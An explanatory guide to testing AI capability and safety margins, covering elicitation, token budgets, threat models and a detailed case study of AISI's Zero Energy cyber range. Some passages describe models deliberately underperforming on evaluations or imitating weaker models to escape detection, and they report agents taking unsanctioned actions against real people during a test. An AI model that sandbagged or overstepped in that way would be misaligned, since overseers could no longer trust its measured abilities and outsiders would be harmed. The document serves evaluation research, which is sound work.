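# Testing Whether an AI System's Reported Capability or Safety Margin Holds Up

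## What a margin is and why test conditions matter

AI developers test their models before release, and some governments and independent groups test them too. They want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, whether its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models and with people. They often express the answer as a capability margin, which is the measured distance between what a system can do and a reference point, such as a danger threshold, a human baseline or another system. A margin measured under one set of conditions may shrink or vanish under others.

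In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a new model 20 computer-security tasks, and the model solves 8 of them, or 40%. The developer had decided beforehand that 60% would be cause for alarm, so it reports a margin of 20 percentage points. That margin becomes the headline result, the one number from the evaluation that people quote and act on.

The margin could be false in at least three ways. The developer may have cut off each attempt early, and with ten times as much computing the same model might solve 13 tasks, or 65%. The tasks may involve finding flaws in short programs, while the feared harm is an intrusion that spreads between machines on a company's network. A model can be mediocre at finding those flaws but good at carrying out such an intrusion, and more computing on the test tasks won't reveal that. Finally, the score may be low by chance. A model that would solve 60% of such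 tasks in the long run still solves 8 or fewer out of 20 about once in every 18 runs of the test.

A test of the wrong skill is especially hard to spot because its score looks normal. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for evaluations to rest on a theory of capability, attributes many failures of AI testing to evaluators treating scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means for the benchmark they are using. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington research institute, gives a real example from biology. In one study, non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the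 multi-stage work. Evaluators who ran only the writing test would report a large effect, while those who ran only the laboratory trial would report no significant effect, and they could both be right about what they measured.

### Four kinds of claim

Developers make four different claims in the language of margins, and different evidence refutes each.

The first claim is that a model is below a danger threshold, meaning that it cannot do some harmful thing well enough to matter. A result at or above the threshold refutes this claim, provided the tester used only means that the feared attacker would also have. Those means may include a second model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that one model may be strong on ideas and weak on implementation while another has the opposite strengths, so an attacker who combines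 them can get past an obstacle that stops each model alone. Showing that the test measured the wrong skill leaves the claim unsupported but does not refute it.

A developer may instead concede that the model has a dangerous ability and claim that its safeguards withstand attack. What would refute this claim depends on its wording. If the claim is that nobody with a given budget can get through, one success within that budget is enough. If the claim is that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeed, a critic has to show a reliably higher rate. The result also depends on the attacker, since an adaptive attacker, who changes approach in response to how the safeguards behave, may succeed where a fixed list of prompts fails. Failed attacks are evidence of safety only if the same attacks tend to work on a model that really is unsafe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes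 the limiting case, in which a procedure draws harmful output 90% of the time from both unsafe and acceptably safe models, so its failure on a given occasion is no evidence about which kind the tester is facing.

The claim that one model leads another rests on two measurements, and an error in either can create the gap. A tester can refute the claim by running both models with the same tools, time, prompts and scoring, and finding that the gap closes or reverses. If a developer spends weeks tuning its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, the gap partly reflects that difference in effort. Developers also use comparisons to argue that a model is safe, in which case a lower score supports the claim. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments in which a developer infers that a new model presents acceptable risk because it scores consistently below one it has already judged safe to release.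 In that case, the false margin comes from too little effort on the new model.

Finally, a claim that a model beats humans depends on the participants' expertise, time and incentives, and on whether they could look things up. The claim fails if better-qualified people match the model, or if the same people do so when given a fair amount of time and a search engine. A weak baseline makes the model look more capable than it is. A strong one can also mislead, because some developers set the danger threshold at expert-level performance and treat it as evidence of safety when novices using the model score well below that. An unusually good panel of experts raises the threshold and makes the model look safer than it is.

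### The conditions behind a score

A test condition is anything the evaluator fixes that could change the result. According to Kaur, a measured rate of harmful output depends on five things: the model, the procedure for drawing the behaviour out, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way the evaluator samples cases. Changing any of the last four changes the measured rate, even though the model stays the same.

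A threat model is a statement of who might cause harm, and with what skill, access, money and time. It might describe a student working alone for a month with an ordinary subscription, or a state laboratory. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers under the EU's AI Act, gives an unusually exact example for protecting models against theft and intrusion. It describes outsiders comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to one million euros and start with no access to the target. Without a description of this kind, a tester cannot say whether a given attempt gave the attacker too many advantages or too few.

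Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools or further training. For example, a tester might tell the model to draft a plan before it writes any code, or train it on a few hundred similar tasks. Elicitation often includes work on a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. A simple scaffold might run the model's program, return the error message and let the model try again. The token budget limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write in one attempt. A model that would finish a task with a million tokens may stop halfway through with a budget of 100,000.

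Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring, but they also make its abilities harder to measure. Suppose a model refuses half the questions on a biology test and the scorer marks each refusal as wrong. The low score then reflects the refusals, and an attacker who gets around them will find that the model knows more. So evaluators use a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals, when they want to measure what the system can do. The Frontier Model Forum argues that ordinary safety training masks capabilities that even attackers with few resources can currently reach with basic further training or tricks that defeat refusals.

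The underlying distinction is the old one between competence and performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Performance is the successful demonstration of that capability. Tests record performance, from which the evaluator has to infer competence.

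### Lower bounds and upper bounds

That inference is much more reliable when the model succeeds than when it fails. If a model solves a task, it can do that task under those conditions, and no later failure changes that, provided the success was genuine and the model had not, say, memorised the answer. If it fails, the tester learns only that it did not succeed on this attempt, with these prompts, tools and budget. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, but a safety claim needs an upper bound.

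A score of 40% on 20 tasks is an estimate affected by luck, and the model's long-run rate under the same conditions could be lower. Once the tester has estimated it precisely, that long-run rate, rather than the score, is a lower bound on what the model could achieve with better elicitation.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. Their main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common class of memory error. Researchers at Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that surrounds the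 model, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. If the alarm level had been 60%, the original result would have shown a margin of 55 points, even though the same model could exceed that level in a single attempt with the new scaffold.

A model may also hold back during testing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) analyses this mathematically, treating both the evaluator and the model as having a limited ability to tell inputs apart. By analogy, an examiner with a good ear will eventually expose a musician who cannot hear the difference between two notes, because the musician gives the same answer for both. But a musician with a finer ear than the examiner's can answer as though it were no better, and the examiner cannot detect the pretence from the answers. Behavioural tests can therefore establish the minimum a model can distinguish, but they cannot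 establish the maximum unless the model cooperates. An evaluator who looks only at behaviour cannot detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. The theorem covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a skill but does not guarantee it. The pretence also depends on the model knowing how its evaluator perceives inputs. Low scores can have more ordinary causes too, such as poor prompts and broken tools, which an evaluator can fix.

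In practice, this problem weakens safety claims less than its strict form suggests, at least for misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart themselves allow that evaluators who worry about human attackers need to find only what those attackers could find, not the model's full potential. If the evaluators are reliably better at elicitation than the attackers, their failure to get dangerous help is evidence that the attackers would fail too, though Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall short of this standard. Statistics can also bound the rate of harmful outputs. Kaur calculates that zero harmful outputs from 520 prompts puts the rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, scored by the same rule and roughly independent of one another, and it does not show what the model could do if someone tried harder.

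A safety claim can therefore have its upper bound, but only under assumptions about who will try to elicit the capability, how hard they will try and with what resources. That bound is much harder to justify for a system that might act against its operators' wishes, because the system could use abilities that no human evaluator managed to elicit.

### Why decisions depend on margins

Developers' own safety policies tie protective measures to capability thresholds. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models that can do this, the company plans to maintain filters, access controls and continual testing by attackers. If it wrongly concluded that a model fell short of the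 threshold, the policy would give it no reason to apply these measures. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The policy describes its thresholds mostly in words, so someone has to choose the score that stands for each. If that person picks 60% when 35% would already be dangerous, the reported margin will be too large even if every measurement is correct.

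The consequences attached to a threshold change over time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions of the same policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

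The link has legal backing in the European Union. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Most relevant providers have signed the voluntary code, which sets out one way to comply. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable with a safety margin included. This margin is extra distance between the measured result and the acceptable limit, to allow for error and change. If the risks are not acceptable on that basis, signatories must take steps such as withholding the model, restricting it or withdrawing it from the market, and then reassess the risks.

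Testing a margin starts with writing down the claim and the conditions it depends on. The tester then tests those conditions by varying the amount of computing and the number of attempts, improving the elicitation, altering the model's weights where outsiders could do so, attacking the safeguards adaptively, and checking that high scores reflect real ability. The remaining steps are to calculate what the results support, decide whether the margin is large enough and for how long, and write a report that others can check.

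## Writing down the claim and the conditions it depends on

A headline result usually gives too little detail to test. If a newspaper reports that a model broke into a company network in five hours, the reader does not know what access the model started with, whether anyone was defending the network or how long the other attempts took. The tester first restates the headline as a full sentence that gives the model version, the task, the success rate and the main conditions. The tester then lists every test condition, including any the evaluator set by accident, and marks whether each makes the model look stronger or weaker than it would be in the threat model. Finally, the tester ranks the conditions by how much each could change the result, because few evaluators have the resources to rerun a test for every one.

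An evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is a good worked example. On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model has to reach an attacker's goal.

### The Zero Energy results

AISI spent five months building and securing the range, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three separate groups of Windows machines and accounts, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks.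 Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no network login. Its goal was to gain control of the research group's Windows machines by recovering the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of the main administrator account. AISI gave the models no hints about how to do this.

AISI built its earlier ranges as chains of weaknesses for a model to work through in order, but the Zero Energy range has no deliberately planted route. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's public authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports second-hand that the reviewers found no complete path to the goal. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five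 hours*.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the cybersecurity simulation in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run.

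### Restating the headline

The headline that most readers saw was that GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK's hardest hacking test in five hours. A full version would read:

> Between 10 and 13 November 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled recovered the research administrator's password hash in all 12 runs on one small simulated network. It had no human help or internet access, and there was no security team to stop it. A router error let it reach internal services from its starting machine.

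This wording is clumsy, but a critic can check every part of it. The phrase "recovered the password hash" describes what AISI scored. The model did not have to find valuable files, remove them or stay hidden for weeks afterwards. The phrase "one small simulated network" is there because all 12 runs were attempts on the same target. They indicate how reliably the model beats that network, but provide very little evidence about what share of other networks it would beat. With only 12 runs, the model's long-run success rate on that network could also be somewhat below 100%.

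The other two models need their own sentences. The one for GPT-6 Astra should mention the run that AISI left out. Counting that run as a failure would give 11 of 12, or 92%, which hardly changes the result. But longer runs are more likely to be interrupted, so leaving out interrupted runs can make a model look slightly faster than it is.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result is a claim that a model falls short, so the written claim should state the budget and where the model got stuck. AISI had a similar case earlier in the year, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a range meant to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT, a detail the final score doesn't show.

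A claim about a margin also needs a reference point. AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets that threshold if it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from end to end, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second ability. The models worked out their own route through a hardened network, which fits the definition well, but the router error let them skip part of the attack, so their attack fits "end to end" less well.

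### Listing the conditions and marking their direction

A tester can find the conditions by following the evaluation from beginning to end: the version of the model, the tools and budget it had, where it started, what the target was like, who was defending it, and what counted as success. The tester needs logs of what the model did as well as documents describing the planned set-up. AISI's own review of Zero Energy missed the router error, according to Diario TI, so a list based on the design would have left out one of the most important conditions.

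The tester has to choose a threat model before marking the directions. The table below assumes a criminal group of moderate skill that pays for the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The group starts outside the network of a mid-sized company that installs updates promptly and has a staffed security team. The conditions come from AISI's caveats, most of them as Help Net Security reports them. The last column gives a judgement of how far each condition could move the result, and the rows run roughly from largest effect to smallest.

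| Condition in the test | Makes the model look | Why | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human or AI defenders | Stronger | Nobody could respond to an attack that lasted for hours | Large |
| Router error gave extra starting access | Stronger | The model could reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines | Large |
| Cyber safeguards disabled | Stronger | The public version refuses many harmful requests | Large |
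| A set of Windows protections turned off | Stronger | It includes a feature that isolates login secrets, and the goal was a login secret | Medium to large |
| Patches from before September 2026 | Stronger | An up-to-date company would have closed some known flaws | Medium |
| Small, fully on-premises network | Unclear | There was less to search, but there were no cloud services, real users or old systems to exploit | Medium |
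| Narrow goal | Stronger | The model did not have to find or remove any data | Small to medium |
| Scaffold with room for improvement | Weaker | A better one could make the model more effective | Small for the success rate, larger for time and cost |
| No human help | Weaker | A skilled person could steer the model away from dead ends | Small for the success rate, larger for time and cost |
| Internet off | Weaker | The model could not look up information or download tools | Small for the success rate, larger for time and cost |
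| Pre-release version | Unclear | The released model may differ slightly | Small |

Several of these directions would change under another threat model. If the attacker has a copy of the model's weights and can remove its safeguards, testing with safeguards disabled matches the real situation and no longer overstates the model's capability. This case may become common, as Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models with comparable cyber abilities during 2027. The patch baseline would also be realistic for a company that takes months to install updates.

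The router error is harder to classify. In a passage that Mathur quotes, AISI describes it as putting the models in a position of "assumed compromise", a security term for starting a test as though an attacker already had a foothold. This is a large advantage over the criminal group in the table, which starts outside. It would be roughly the right starting point for a dishonest employee or a group that had already taken over a machine inside the company, although the models had no login credentials and many real intruders do. Real networks also contain mistakes that their owners have missed, and a model that finds and uses one has shown a skill that matters to attackers. But the same mistake was there in every run, so the test cannot show how often the model would find a comparable one elsewhere.

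Cutting off the internet made the task less realistic, but it kept the models from harming outsiders and from looking up solutions, which makes a success easier to trust. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an earlier test in which models had open internet access and some safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. However, an offline test may understate what the model could do with a search engine.

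### Ranking the conditions

Conditions can be ranked by how much the result would probably change if they were altered to match the threat model, which depends on what the result was. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, so removing its handicaps could not have raised its score, though a better scaffold might have made it faster or cheaper, or helped it beat a harder network. For anyone who doubts that success rate, only the conditions that helped the model are worth investigating.

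The priorities are reversed for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed even though its safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. That makes it less likely to succeed against a defended company under otherwise similar conditions. The conditions that matter for its result are the ones that held it back, such as the scaffold and the token budget, because changing them could overturn it. So the same row of the table can matter a great deal for one model's claim and hardly at all for another's.

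Conditions that removed a whole obstacle for GPT-6.2 Astra should rank above those that made an obstacle easier to pass, so the lack of defenders comes first. The range ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to the warnings. This set-up does not show whether the model can work quietly, because it could set off any number of alarms without a defender shutting it out. Noisy behaviour in the logs would not prove that it cannot work quietly, either. According to Diario TI, Haigh thinks such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if the defenders react in time.

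Safeguards also rank high, and there is some separate evidence about them. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the model's cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the share of requests refused, not the share of attacks like the one on Zero Energy that safeguards would stop. An attack on a network involves a long series of actions. An early refusal might end the attack, or the attacker might rephrase the request and carry on. OpenAI also monitors accounts, which a refusal rate does not capture.

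The Windows protections are hard to rank without more detail. AISI turned off a group of features called virtualization-based security because they worked badly on the range's simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, isolates stored login secrets from the rest of the system. This condition belongs near the top of the list if most successful runs depended on secrets that Credential Guard would have protected, and near the bottom if the models got what they needed in other ways. Someone with access to the logs of the 23 successful runs could narrow this down, and check how many runs relied on the router error, without running the models again.

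### The fastest run and the typical run

Most headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5.3 hours and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Both sets of figures are accurate, but only the median supports a claim about typical performance.

The fastest run shows that the model can finish an attack of this kind in about five hours, so a security team whose plans assume at least ten would have to change them. But that time is a misleading forecast for a single attempt, since only one run in 12 went that fast. The fastest time also depends on how many runs the evaluator makes, and 100 runs of the same model would probably have produced a shorter one.

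For somebody planning one attempt, the median is a better guide, although about half of attempts would take longer. An attacker who wanted a fast result could start 12 copies at once and stop the others when the first one finished, but would have to pay for all 12. The fastest and median runs both cost around $10 an hour, so 12 copies running for 5.3 hours would cost about $600 to $700, at least 12 times the headline figure. Twelve simultaneous attacks on one company would probably also be easier to notice.

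The dollar amounts also need a condition. Diario TI notes that they are based on OpenAI's public prices, but the public version of the model has its safeguards on, so a member of the public cannot buy the system that AISI tested for $168. A thief with a copy of the model would have to pay for hardware instead, and that cost could be quite different.

Comparisons between models should use the same statistic for each. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so by the median GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast and about 60% cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra would look eight times as fast if its fastest run were compared with GPT-6 Astra's median. News reports also compared the five hours with the five months AISI needed to build the range, but breaking into a network is a different task from designing and securing one. A human baseline would require skilled people to attack the same network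 from the same starting point.

### In what sense the result is a floor

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as calling its findings a conservative estimate that readers should treat as "a floor, not a ceiling". But the models faced no defenders and had extra access and weakened protections, so the result might seem to overstate what they can do.

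The claim makes sense if we separate the conditions that limit the attacker's effort from those that set the difficulty of the task. The scaffold, the budget and the lack of human help limit effort. Like any capability score, AISI's result under those limits is a floor on what an attacker with better tools or a skilled partner could achieve on the same network.

Adding defenders or fixing the router gives the model a different, harder task, and success on the easier task doesn't guarantee any minimum level of success on the harder one. AISI's result is therefore a lower bound on the models' ability in this setting, but not on their success against a defended company.

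A score of 12 out of 12 cannot go any higher, so "not a ceiling" can only mean that the models might be faster or cheaper than they appeared, or might succeed at harder tasks. AISI says it believes their capabilities go further because it saw behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of cryptography and how operating systems work internally. This is good evidence that the models were doing more than following a memorised route, and it makes success on other unfamiliar networks more plausible, but how much more is a matter of judgement until someone tests them on such networks.

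Success on one evaluator's hardest test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another evaluator's scale, so claims about harder targets need caution. GPT-6 Astra completed AISI's hardest range in all 11 of its finished runs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which models look for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, and it solved none in the top category, Elite. The two evaluators' results don't contradict each other, because the tests measure different skills under different conditions. Difficulty labels can mislead even within one scale, since the model did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

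In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh argues that the progress of these models changes the calculation of risk for every organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also says that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, and he thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own. That inference is reasonable for a company with weaker protections and nobody watching for intruders. It is less well supported for companies that run mainly on cloud services, because the range contained no cloud services and attacking them may call for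 other skills.

### Which reruns would settle the most

AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to test two starting positions separately, one outside the network and one inside, which would directly address the router error. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded from both positions, the extra access would no longer be a serious objection to the result. If it succeeded only from inside, protection would depend mostly on the outer defences, and a company would be in danger as soon as an attacker got past them by some other means, such as a stolen password. If it failed from both, the result would be harder to explain, and would suggest that the accidental access was more useful than an ordinary foothold or that some other change to the range had made the difference.

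A run against active defenders would probably be even more informative for the criminal group in the table. The evaluator could give a security team the tools and staffing of a typical mid-sized company and record when the team first noticed the model, how far the model had got by then, and whether the team removed it. The evaluator should tell the model that detection counts against it, because otherwise the test would not measure how well it can hide. Since the median run took more than 15 hours, the outcome might depend heavily on whether anyone was on duty at night.

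A single rerun could include both the Windows protections and the newer patches, though it would need machines on which the protections work properly. AISI also did not measure how much the models help a human attacker. A trial in which people of moderate skill attacked the range with and without the model would be closer to the original threat model than another run of the model alone. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the first rerun to try is one with a larger budget and a better scaffold, since those changes are most likely to turn its failures into successes.

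The evaluator also has to decide whether to change these conditions together or one at a time. Suppose AISI fixed the router, added defenders, turned on the missing protections and installed the latest patches all at once. If the model still succeeded, one set of runs would be enough to rule out four objections, but if it failed, nobody would know which change had stopped it. It is therefore better to change everything together when the evaluator expects the model to succeed, and one condition at a time when failure seems more likely. Running the model another 12 times would cost around $2,000, at about $168 per run, so the main expenses would be rebuilding the network and paying the people who defend it.

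## Varying the compute and the number of attempts

A model that fails a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Zero Energy, may have had too few tokens or attempts to succeed. The evaluator can check this by allowing more tokens, more attempts or both, without changing the task. The check matters most for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, because recent agents have become much better at using a large allowance.

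An evaluator can use extra compute in two ways, which AISI's mid-2026 study *More compute, more capability* calls serial and parallel. In serial use, the agent gets one long run, with time to try a command, read the error, drop the approach and start on another. In parallel use, it gets several separate, shorter runs, and the evaluator usually counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds.

Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. Individual tasks vary a lot, but on average the agent used about five to ten times as many tokens on a task that takes a person ten times as long. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter for a danger threshold.

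Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to ignore the effect of larger budgets. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that most models stopped improving far below their token limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, explains that earlier models lost track of their work and recovered badly from mistakes, so larger budgets mostly raised costs without improving results. For that study, AISI allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security company Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, or exchanges between a model and its tools. Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that its samples were too small to establish exact success rates, and that the software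 around the models may account for part of the gain.

More compute can raise a model's score without adding new skill. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of breaking encryption schemes, Claude Mythos 5 succeeded on 42 of the 49 first-tier tasks with two hours per task, and on 47 with sixteen hours. The paper concludes that the extra time let the model build and run attacks but did not improve its cryptanalysis. This distinction helps predict which harder schemes the model might break next, but it matters less to the owner of a system that the model can break given the extra time.

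### Running a budget sweep

A budget sweep can measure success at many token budgets without separate runs for each. The evaluator runs every task several times up to the highest budget and logs how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that succeeded within that budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) built their curves this way in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. A model that is told its limit may use its tokens differently, so a few runs actually limited to the smaller budget are worth doing to check that the scores agree.

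The budget axis should be logarithmic, so that equal steps multiply the budget by the same factor. AISI found that every doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. On a linear axis, this kind of curve seems to flatten even though the next doubling would add as much as the last.

To judge whether a curve really has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope at the cap:

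> slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from doubling the tokens by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) gives the slope in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If 40% of runs succeed within 25 million tokens and 43% within 50 million, the slope is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat any slope below 1 point as a plateau.

That rule is very sensitive to single runs. On a set of 71 tasks with five runs each, one success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.9, which counts as a plateau, but a second success raises the slope to 1.9, which doesn't. On 12 tasks with five runs each, a single late success gives a slope of 5.5. Reports should therefore give the number of runs alongside the slope.

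McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five public benchmarks, giving them more than the usual budget. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and the software summarised their earlier work when it grew too long. The table shows the average gains. For the two software benchmarks, the usual budget is the upper end of a range that the researchers estimated from time and turn limits.

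| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
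| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and HealthBench both look negligible, but they have different implications because the budgets grew by very different amounts. The TerminalBench budget rose by only 37%, and at that rate of improvement a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. All six models were still improving at the cap. The HealthBench budget rose more than 600-fold, and scores barely improved.

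Evaluators should find out why a curve is flat before treating it as a limit of the model. On HealthBench, nearly every run ended because the model kept repeating the same answer, so most of the 10 million tokens went unused. This shows that the model could not use more tokens to improve its answers in this set-up, but it might with a different scaffold. A curve can also flatten because of turn limits, timeouts, or a test on which the model already scores near the maximum. Evaluators should report how many failed runs used the whole budget and how many stopped for another reason.

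### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, an older AISI cyber range, shows how a cap can hide an ability completely. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. The network has a planted attack route and no defenders, and setting off alerts carries no penalty.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports runs of up to 100 million tokens. Models completed more steps as the token budget rose, across the whole range tested. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps.

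No model that AISI tested finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million tokens would have recorded no completed attacks and might have reported a comfortable safety margin. The average number of steps completed gives earlier warning than the count of completed attacks, because it can rise for months before the first full success.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. On its own, the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally able versions would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a range the earlier one had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A margin measured on one checkpoint may therefore not hold for the next, even if the product's name stays the same.

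AISI reports that the first checkpoint was still improving at the cap of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with a larger token budget could do better than its 3 in 10. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint's average progress had levelled off by the cap, high but short of completion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off much lower, apparently because it could not get past the harder steps.

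A budget of 50 million tokens was large by the standards of early 2026 but can now be too small. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a 50-million cap would have made at least half of its successful runs fail.

### Cyber time horizons

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The evaluator estimates how long each task would take a human expert, fits a curve of the model's success rate against that time, and finds the length at which success drops to a chosen level. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, mainly uses a level of 80%. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the tasks in AISI's suite. The suite's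 tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

AISI chose the cap of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. In November 2025 the institute estimated that horizons under this cap were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether their results marked a new, faster trend.

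The estimate of 4.7 months doesn't depend heavily on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check cannot detect an error that affects every model, such as a poor estimate of how long the hardest tasks take people. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from the results of METR, a non-profit that estimates time horizons. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which tested its cyber tasks with ten professional experts, estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus used METR's method, so the studies could share that method's weaknesses, but they used different tasks,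 which makes it less likely that the trend comes from a quirk of AISI's suite.

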